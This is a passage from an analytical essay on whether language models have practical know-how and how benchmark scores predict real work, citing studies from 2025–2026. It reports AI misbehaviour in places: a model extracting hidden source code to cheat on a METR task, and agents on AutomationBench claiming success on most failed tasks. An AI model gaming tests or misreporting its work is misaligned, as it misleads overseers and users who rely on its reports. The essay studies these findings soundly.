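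Driverless taxis are also a problem for Collins, who used dealing with traffic as his example of collective knowledge and did not expect machines to have such knowledge in the foreseeable future. The taxis have learned the customs of a few places without a human childhood, though he could reply that they could not adapt to new places as a visiting driver would.

### Learning without stated rules

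A machine might acquire practical know-how because a neural network doesn't need anyone to state a rule. Céline Budding, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system with explicit knowledge stores a statement of the rule and looks it up. A system that merely conforms behaves as the rule describes, perhaps for unrelated reasons. For example, a program that sorts pictures of cats from dogs might conform to a rule about ears while responding to the shape of the pupils. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it stores no statement of it but has a single internal mechanism that produces all the behaviour the rule covers.

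Researchers can test for such a mechanism by interfering with it. Budding describes experiments in which Meng and colleagues found the part of a model that was most active in recalling a landmark's location and altered it so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model's answers changed across many differently worded questions, and one answer described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. If the model had memorised separate sentences about the tower, changing one would have left the others unchanged. Budding calls the evidence preliminary.

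The experiments concern facts about landmarks, so they don't show that a model has any skill. But they do undermine the idea that a language model is a store of facts to which someone would have to add know-how. Even its factual knowledge consists only of tendencies to respond in certain ways, which makes it a little more like Ryle's practised chess player than like a rule book.

There is also evidence that models can extract know-how that experts have trouble stating. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used online tutoring conversations in which a child makes a mistake in mathematics. For each mistake, they had a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. An earlier team had interviewed four experts about how they decide what to say and turned the interviews into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues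 gave 320 of the conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to write out the experts' thinking as a series of steps.

They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave them one of the guides or none, and compared their replies with the experts' replies to the same mistakes. The final sample was 456 people. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. On average, novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. The gap was 0.43 with the guide from the interviews. It disappeared with GPT-4o's guide, with novices scoring 0.09 points above the experts. When GPT-4o wrote its guide without the conversations, the gap was 0.48, about the same as with the experts' own guide. The further improvement therefore came from studying what the experts did, as Polanyi would have predicted.

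The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Compared with the experts' guide, GPT-4o's guide made replies significantly more caring but not significantly more useful, and nobody measured whether any child learned more. Two of its steps, acknowledging the child's effort and finishing with encouragement, are easy to follow and easy to reward. The scores are also doubtful. In a related experiment, GPT-4o both wrote and graded replies, and it rated the experts' replies only 0.04 points higher than those it had written without guidance. Either expert tutors have almost no advantage over an unaided chatbot, or the scoring misses much of what makes them experts.

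The knowledge GPT-4o found was relational in Collins's sense, because it could be written down. The conversations were also already in text. The method would not have helped with the laser unless somebody had recorded where each group put its capacitor.

### The talk of expert groups

Collins and Thorne think the hardest know-how for a machine to acquire from text is the kind people learn in conversation. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that radically criticised their standard method of detection. A physics professor had written it, and one reader called it "professionally done", but they all declined to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and they saw it as a typical attack on relativity, a kind of paper whose time had passed. Physicists learn to make such judgements during a long apprenticeship,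 mostly by talking to one another. Language models have no access to those conversations, and the published literature includes the paper but rarely the reasons for ignoring it.

Some of these reasons are less private than Collins and Thorne suggest. Anyone can look up an author's record or see that a journal's contributors mostly cite one another, and so can a model with a search engine. Collins and Thorne grant that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" from written sources. But they object that a statistical measure of what physicists usually take seriously would also reject every radical new idea, while physicists consider some wild ideas when they respect the person proposing them.

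They also discount the progress of language models. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of a well-known probability puzzle, but a year or so later models could solve it. Collins and Thorne think the models had absorbed what people wrote about the failure, or their developers had corrected them by hand, rather than that the models had learned to reason better. They say that models have reached PhD level at searching the literature but not at original thought.

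Later results count against this part of their argument. No existing text contained the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The models behind AlphaProof Nexus, an AI system for mathematics, also had no solutions to copy when they solved 9 of 353 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, a result that Chuma and colleagues cite. In systems of this type, a model proposes steps in a proof and a program checks them. The earlier system AlphaProof also learned from the results of those checks. This is practice, which Ryle said produces know-how, and it allows a model to improve without anybody writing anything new. It works best where a computer can distinguish success from failure quickly and easily, as it can in proofs and much of programming, but no such checker exists for whether a physics paper deserves attention.

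The social half of their argument has held up better. Chuma and colleagues report that the mathematician Terence Tao noticed in 2026 that results found with AI often lead to fewer talks, seminars and collaborations than human proofs normally do. Some people who present these results can't answer questions about them. The results are correct, but nobody has acquired the feel for the subject that normally comes from finding them.

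Collins and Thorne don't claim that the barrier is permanent. Models can increasingly handle speech, and Collins and Thorne imagine one joining a community of physicists and learning as Collins did over 45 years. They think that, like Collins, it would still lack a general training in physics. On their account, a machine lacks collective knowledge mainly because nobody has admitted it to such a community and trained it in the right order.

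### Defining a concept and using it

A student who can define a sonnet can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They began by asking why short exams work on people at all. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a question or two will expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if a person can answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. In their notation, *f* is one way of sorting examples into right and wrong, *f\** is the correct way, and *S* is the keystone:

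*if f is a way that a human might understand the concept, and f agrees with f\* on every question in S, then f = f\**

The inference depends on the words "a human might". A machine could answer every question in *S* correctly and still misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have impressed a Russian empress.

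"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed to use the ones they had defined correctly. They were wrong about 27% of the time when judging whether something was an example of the concept, where guessing would be wrong half the time. (The paper doubles this figure, to 0.55, so that 1 means no better than guessing.) They also failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and equally often when asked to edit one. In one case GPT-4o explained correctly that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that they didn't.

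These are large failures, but the study had no human control group. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. The 40% figures would be easier to interpret if we knew how many economics students can invent a correct game when asked. Models also varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to produce a correct example 23% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the time.

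Later work suggests that the gap between stating knowledge and using it depends heavily on the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character in a story knows with how well they use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. For instance, a model might correctly answer that a shopper doesn't know the milk has gone off, then predict that she will put it back. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the mental state in 99.4% of cases and applied it correctly in 27.5%. Across the models on that benchmark, the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. On another it was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third a Qwen model was 7.3 points better at a more applied type of question. Intervening in how the models reasoned closed part of the gap. If a model improves when told to think step by step, it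 must already have had some of the ability, so it is too strong to say that it can't apply what it knows.

### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong action

A model can also work out the right action and then do something else, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it with a simple game. A player faces several buttons, each of which pays out a random amount around its own hidden average, and has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. A player who always presses the best button so far may never discover a better one. A standard method gives each button a score that favours neglected ones. In one common version, the score is

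*average payout so far + √(2 × ln(total presses) ÷ presses of this button)*

Suppose that after 20 presses in total, the red button has paid 0.5 on average over 16 presses, and the green button, pressed once, has paid 0.3. Red scores about 1.1 and green about 2.7, so the player should press green, although a greedy player would press red.

Schmied and colleagues tested three versions of Gemma 2, a family of small models that Google released in 2024. The models' reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but when it was correct, they still chose the greedy action, the button that had paid best so far, 64% of the time. When there were ten buttons, the two larger models tried 65% of them on average and the smallest tried 40%. After about ten presses, the models mostly stopped trying new buttons. Training them by trial and error on the game's payouts made them explore more and narrowed the gap between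 their reasoning and their choices.

The models were small even for 2025, and by default they had only 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, to think and answer. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the measurement on a small Qwen model, also from 2024, with three buttons. The model's reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of steps, and in those steps it chose the correct button 41.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from pressing at random. A version with extra training on a different task, reading scientific papers, reached 50.3%. Both results show that the gap exists in small models and that training can shrink it, but neither provides much evidence about the best models of 2026.

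*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested 2026 models on something closer to a real job. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each managed the stock of a simulated electronics importer in fifty runs of 26 weeks. Trouble could arise in six places that the models couldn't observe directly, including the port, the suppliers and customer demand. They had to infer it from noisy weekly reports, place an order and write down what they thought was happening. Shipping by sea costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes a week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. A shortage of 20 units therefore costs $80 to prevent if the manager foresees it in time to ship by sea, $300 if the manager notices later and has to use air freight, and $400 if the manager does nothing.

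Deb and Krishnan scored each model by its costs. A score of 0 meant that it did as well as a simple rule that ignores the reports and always tops up the stock to a fixed level. A score of 1 meant that it did as well as a program that gets the same reports as the model, calculates the probability of each hidden problem and tests possible orders against about 200 simulated futures. If the simple rule cost $5,000 over the 26 weeks and the program cost $3,000, a score of 0.62 would mean a cost of $3,760, and −0.23 would mean $5,460.

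Those were the best and worst scores among the four models. All four identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. But two of them did worse overall than the rule that doesn't detect problems, even though they named the problems slightly faster than the other two. They also ran out of stock less often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly. They seem to have overreacted by paying more for protection than it was worth.

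This is good evidence that in mid-2026 models could still diagnose a problem correctly and then manage it badly. Part of the gap may come from missing information, because the reference program knew the exact probability that each problem would start or persist, while the models got only a description in words. To plan around a blocked port, for example, it helps to know how long blockages usually last. Stanley and Williamson could therefore argue that the models lacked relevant facts. There are no scores for human managers, so we don't know whether people would have done better.

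Some gaps of this kind disappear when the model gets a tool. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may write a correct algorithm but make mistakes when carrying it out itself, and that passing the algorithm to an ordinary program that runs code avoids these mistakes. Whether the model "can do" the task then depends on whether the tester counts the program as part of the model, as an employer certainly would. This solution doesn't work for calming an angry client, because nobody has written an algorithm for that.

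### Knowing when not to act

Practical competence includes knowing when to hold back, so a failure to act on knowledge can be hard to distinguish from good judgement. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models from that year on decisions about cancer treatment. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, the models had the relevant knowledge but did not commit to a decision. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate, but only because it committed more readily, often to the wrong action. The researchers note that a wrong commitment in a clinic is far worse than a recommendation to consult further. A low rate of hesitation is therefore not desirable in itself.

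*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests acting and holding back together, using 263 pairs of tasks. A model gets credit for a pair only if it acts when it should and holds back when it should. The 17 models tested scored between 33.0% (GPT-4o) and 59.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). On average they were 21 percentage points more accurate at acting than at holding back, and the models that were better at completing tasks were not meaningfully better at holding back. One possible reason is that people mostly write about what somebody did, and seldom about the times an experienced worker looked at a job and left it alone.

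### Passing know-how on to people

A model that can't do a practical task might still help a person do it. Two randomised trials tested this, and in both, the models helped much less than one would expect from their knowledge.

Andrew Bean and colleagues reported the first in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and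 chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than participants without a model.

In the conversations, people often left out important symptoms and didn't always notice when the model mentioned the right condition. A good doctor asks follow-up questions and checks that the patient has understood. Written exams don't test this skill, because the examiner has already gathered and organized the facts. The users are partly to blame, but doctors work with the same kind of people. Models could narrow this gap by asking better questions, without learning any more medicine.

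Hong and colleagues ran the second trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do a series of biology tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. About four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with about five people without them (6.6%).

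So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. The group with AI help did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from mildly harmful to very useful. The trial does show that a mid-2025 model could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. As of October 2026, nobody had published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

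## How well do test scores predict performance at real work?

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra may be much better at mathematics than at paperwork, but these percentages don't establish that, because the tests differ in how hard they are and in what earns credit.

| Test | What the model has to do | What earns credit | Astra |
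|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | The right final answer | 97.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Redo projects that professionals have completed, with the software they use | Output that matches a hidden reference, probably with partial credit | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Run office errands across several simulated business programs | Every record in the right state at the end | 41.4% |

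In an example from *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a video meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to find the company's policy in a spreadsheet, work out which event takes priority, rename the other one and post a summary that includes both ID numbers. Shepard and Salimans built the test at Zapier, which sells automation software, and made easy tasks harder, for instance by adding decoy records. They also wrote some simple tasks with explicit instructions, on which even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 97%. Astra's 41.4% therefore depends partly on how many complications Shepard and Salimans added. *AutomationBench* gives no score for an office worker, so an employer can't tell from the figure whether Astra is worse than the staff.

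AutomationBench gives no credit for a task that is nearly finished, on the grounds that businesses don't want half-completed work. Other tests give partial credit. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 22.0% of the projects in full, but its average with partial credit was about 40%. OpenAI lists 48.7% for the same model on that test, so the 59.3% it lists for Astra probably includes partial credit too. OpenAI also labels Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the computer-use test, a partial score, although some press reports treated it as the share of tasks that Astra finished.

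The difference between partial scores and full completion grows with the length of the job. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that full completion falls almost to zero on the longest workflows while partial scores stay high. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a single mistake spoils the job, it will finish about 36% of 20-step jobs and 5% of 60-step jobs.

OpenAI's announcement gives five models' scores on both the mathematics test and the office errands, so we can roughly check whether the mathematics scores predict the errand scores.

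| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 31.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 26.9% |

The correlation across all five models is about 0.5, but it falls to about −0.2 without Astra, which came first on both tests. Claude Opus 5 is the weakest of the other four at mathematics and the second best at errands. Five models are far too few for a firm estimate, but these scores give little reason to infer a model's office skills from its mathematics.

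Models with nearly the same score can succeed at different tasks. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.9% on AutomationBench and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6%, yet Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus completed.

### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it finds one:

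1. METR pays professionals to do tasks as quickly as they can, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has to rely on estimates.
2. The model attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. A program marks the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
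3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. It reads off the length at which the chance is 50%, and the length at which it is 80%.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It amounts to

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)*

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a two-hour task, 50% on an eight-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore two hours.

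An eight-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people eight hours. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. Success rates also vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it reliably completed could use it for those with much more confidence than a 50% success rate would justify.

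Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

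The warning is necessary because METR can only find where a model starts to fail if its tests include enough tasks that are too hard for it. Opus 4.6 already solved some of the hardest tasks, so the plausible range for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Analysis choices also matter more when few hard tasks are left. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, which cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had changed its set of tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

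Cheating also makes test scores harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, which takes some skill, but not the skill METR wanted to measure. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

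In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

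In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, objects to the 50% standard. He argues that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all, and that an 80% or 95% standard would leave plenty of room for improvement on the existing tasks. METR answers that the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short. Marcus's point still matters to anyone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised. At 80% success, the horizon for Mythos was about four hours.

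### Judging finished work

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, comes closer to how employers judge work. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied samples of their work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, along with the instructions and files for each. Experts in the same occupation compared each sample with a model's version without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI later reported about 71% for GPT-5.2, released that December.

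About a month after GDPval, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index. It consists of 240 whole projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including architectural designs, animated videos and games. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version of each project. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them.

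AI systems from 2025 looked almost equal to people on GDPval and nearly useless on the freelance projects, though both tests used professionals' real work. The main reason is probably the kind of work. Most GDPval tasks require a document, and the model gets the files it needs. Many of the freelance projects involve several kinds of file and specialised visual software, and one missing or broken part can make the whole delivery unacceptable. The figures are too old to describe current agents, but anyone who had seen only one of these results that autumn would have badly misjudged how the same generation of AI would do on the other test.

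*GDPx* (2026), by Kan, Megalaa and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, presents a newer test meant to replace GDPval. It covers 11 fields in which they expect AI to earn the most, including chip design, finance, law and biology. Agents had up to eight hours for each task, and in finance they had to find what they needed among thousands of files. The best model scored 12%. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article from the Turkish technology site Tamindir, reports that this was Claude Opus 5.5 and that Astra came third with 9.6%.

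These low scores may also understate what the models can do. According to Tamindir, safety filters held back both Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Astra comes first without the three fields where the filters intervened. A model that refuses to do a biology task may still be able to do it. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and benefit if models appear to need more training. Every model scored zero in law, although the legal software company Harvey told OpenAI that Astra works like a discerning lawyer. A customer's praise is weak evidence, but the zeros could also reflect very strict marking.

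### Success rates inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have also published how often AI succeeds at real tasks inside their own companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these figures to estimate an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. It compares these horizons with estimates that combine METR's results with an index of general capability. Those estimates are roughly six hours, or 41 times Google's figure, and nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's.

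Much of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, much like contractors on their first day. A job that takes such a person five hours counts as a five-hour task, though someone who already knows the code may need only 30 minutes. Naam reports an estimate that this difference could account for a factor of up to ten, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain.

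Messier work probably explains some of the rest of the gap, but the comparison is rough. The benchmark figure is an extrapolation, because nobody had measured these models on METR's tasks. Employees also sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible request, and the workplace figure counts the result as the agent's failure. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, but the right adjustment is uncertain. Even so, errors of this kind seem unlikely to account for the difference between nine minutes and six hours.

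Employees' impressions don't settle the question. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of Anthropic's internal data that autumn. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times).

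### Research and shopkeeping

Open-ended research has no known correct answers to check against, so other researchers are the best available judges. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in which they gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results, but the cause wasn't an inability to write or run code, since the agents did all the engineering. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and people who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly.

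METR's November tests had a similar result. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results on both tasks depend on the judges' taste, so they are less precise than results on a coding test. But much of a senior researcher's job also depends on taste, such as deciding which experiment is worth a month of work.

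Running a shop requires a different kind of judgement, because mistakes accumulate. A manager who gives away stock in March has less money for rent in April. In 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set prices and chatted with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and told some customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

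In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money. The organisers also made the model check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Ordinary business procedures like this seem to have helped in addition to the better models, as they help inexperienced human managers. Customers could still talk the model into bad deals, and the customers in a benchmark seldom spend weeks looking for a manager's weak points.

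Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, describes a larger trial that went worse, in which a San Francisco shop run by an AI lost $62,000 in its first four months. New shops with human managers often lose money too, so the loss alone proves little. The AI's mistakes are more revealing. It reportedly fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests without thinking about them, although a model could easily pass a written exam on paying rent and arranging cover for absent staff.

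### How scores can overstate competence

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Employers can check a test for job applicants by hiring people with a range of scores and seeing who does well at the job. AI companies could do the same with models, but they have published little beyond the data Naam used. Without such follow-up, critics have to look for differences between the tests and the work.

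Benchmark designers favour tasks that a program can mark. Sun and colleagues wanted projects from real professional practice, but they would not accept "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody could mark the result objectively. They preferred asking the agent to reproduce an existing game, so that a program could compare the copy with the original. This tests technical skill, but not the ability to judge whether a new game is fun, which a studio also needs.

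AI companies also favour training tasks where a computer can recognise success, because practice by trial and error works best on them. The tests therefore concentrate on the kinds of work that models have improved at most through training, so their scores probably exaggerate how much models have improved at everything else. METR gave the same warning about its finding on Anthropic, according to Infobae.

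Another AI model can grade work that a simple program can't, but it may be a poor judge. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested such judges on 1,373 pairs of instructions and recordings, drawn from 166 hours of people using computers. To create failures, the researchers paired a recording with the instructions for a closely related job, so that the work looked complete but didn't match the request. The judges differed drastically in how often they accepted valid work and rejected failures, so an incompetent agent could score well if its judge were lenient.

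A model may also score well on a test because the questions were in its training data. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Astra scored 100% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the vulnerabilities had appeared in the models' training data, so it built a new test using only vulnerabilities from the previous three months. On that test, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. Earlier exposure probably explains part of the drop, though the new vulnerabilities may also have been harder to exploit. Agents' Last Exam keeps about 90% of its tasks private to limit this problem.

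Complete instructions make tests easier than real work. METR says its tasks are self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both people and models, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with the project and tacit knowledge. OpenAI's newer test of everyday tasks has a related weakness. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that about 100 users wrote the tasks and the personal context they would give the model. Astra scored 93.1% at finding a kindergarten after a move, but a parent who can list everything that matters about a kindergarten has already done a good part of the thinking.

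Tests also differ from real work in that mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that, by METR's own account, very few of its tasks punish mistakes, few require the agent to economise on a scarce resource, and none involves cooperating or competing with other agents. METR's results are still good evidence of what models can't do, since a model that fails a tidy programming task is unlikely to manage a messy one. They are weaker evidence of what models can do unsupervised. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost no guide to whether AI will soon replace workers.

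The difference between tests and real work matters most when an agent wrongly reports that it has finished. On AutomationBench, Shepard and Salimans found that Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. Typically, an agent dealt with some of the emails on a list and then reported that it had dealt with all of them. A test scores this the same as an admitted failure, but in an office nobody follows up the missing emails, because everyone thinks the job is done.

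### How scores can understate competence

Flawed tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a program tests each proposed solution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might require a specific function name that wasn't in the instructions, for example. A programmer who solved all 500 problems correctly might therefore score only about 84%.

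The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Models could therefore pass by remembering solutions or fail despite writing correct ones, and nobody could tell from the total score how far these errors cancelled out. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that many developers had switched to, also found flawed tests.

A poorly suited harness can make a capable model look incompetent. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 completed 7.2% of the projects with OpenAI's own Codex harness but 20.5% with OpenClaw. The newer GPT-5.5 varied much less, completing between 19.1% and 24.0% across five harnesses. On AutomationBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 9.6% to 14.3% when it received only the tools it needed, but this also made the task easier because it no longer had to search for them.

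But a better harness can't fix every failure. Sun and colleagues found that roughly three quarters of Opus 4.7's failures in the Claude Code harness came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. When agents lacked specialised knowledge, they tended to write makeshift scripts instead of using the profession's software.

Some tests also can't reward an agent for asking a sensible question. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a user asks for a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked silently for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. Most clients would prefer to be asked, but AutomationBench allows no conversation after the first instruction, so an agent that waited for an answer would fail.

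Slow adoption is also weak evidence that AI can't do the work. Sun and colleagues cite AI's muted economic effect as a reason to suspect that benchmarks miss something important about real work. But a company may hold back because it can't tell when an agent has made a mistake, or doesn't know who would be liable for one. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. Their distrust is partly about competence, since a worker whose mistakes are hard to detect is less useful than a worker who makes just as many obvious mistakes.

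The strongest reason to expect AI to get better at real work is that scores on work-like tests have risen quickly. The best score on AutomationBench was 9.9% in April 2026, and OpenAI reported 41.4% for Astra in September. On OpenAI's everyday tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% and Astra scored 80%.

However, a rising test score can also mean that models are getting better at that kind of test. Half of the AutomationBench errands are public, and developers can train models on them with automatic rewards. Naam finds that the horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. By his figures, models are improving at real work, but more slowly than at the tests.

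## What do the main definitions of human-level AI measure?

The main definitions of human-level AI measure different things, so a machine can meet one and fall far short of another. A robot that could do most jobs might be slow to learn anything new. A system with perfect scores on every mental test might be unable to do a day's paid work.

Aguilera Briones sorted the definitions in circulation into six families according to what each counts as the achievement. Five families offer something to measure. The other is the view that AGI has no threshold to define. Aguilera Briones then scored a leading example from each of the five as low, partial or high on these points:

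- whether competent people would agree on the result of a test
- whether the machine needs a broad range of abilities
- whether the definition states how independently the machine must act
- whether it specifies whom or what to compare the machine with
- whether the rule stays the same over time

No family scored high on all five. A separate audit recorded who wrote each definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it and who can change it.

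Aguilera Briones also used the families to judge the common claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Family | What counts as the achievement | Does the claim succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Doing tasks as well as people do | It can, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic substitution | Doing people's jobs | Unclear without evidence that AI can replace workers in general |
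| Levels | A place on a scale of skill and breadth | No, because the systems were still at the "Emerging" level |
| Mental abilities | Matching an educated adult across the whole range of abilities | No, because the systems lacked long-term memory |
| Learning | Picking up unfamiliar tasks efficiently | No, because they failed most puzzles of a new kind |
| No threshold | Nothing | The question has no yes-or-no answer |

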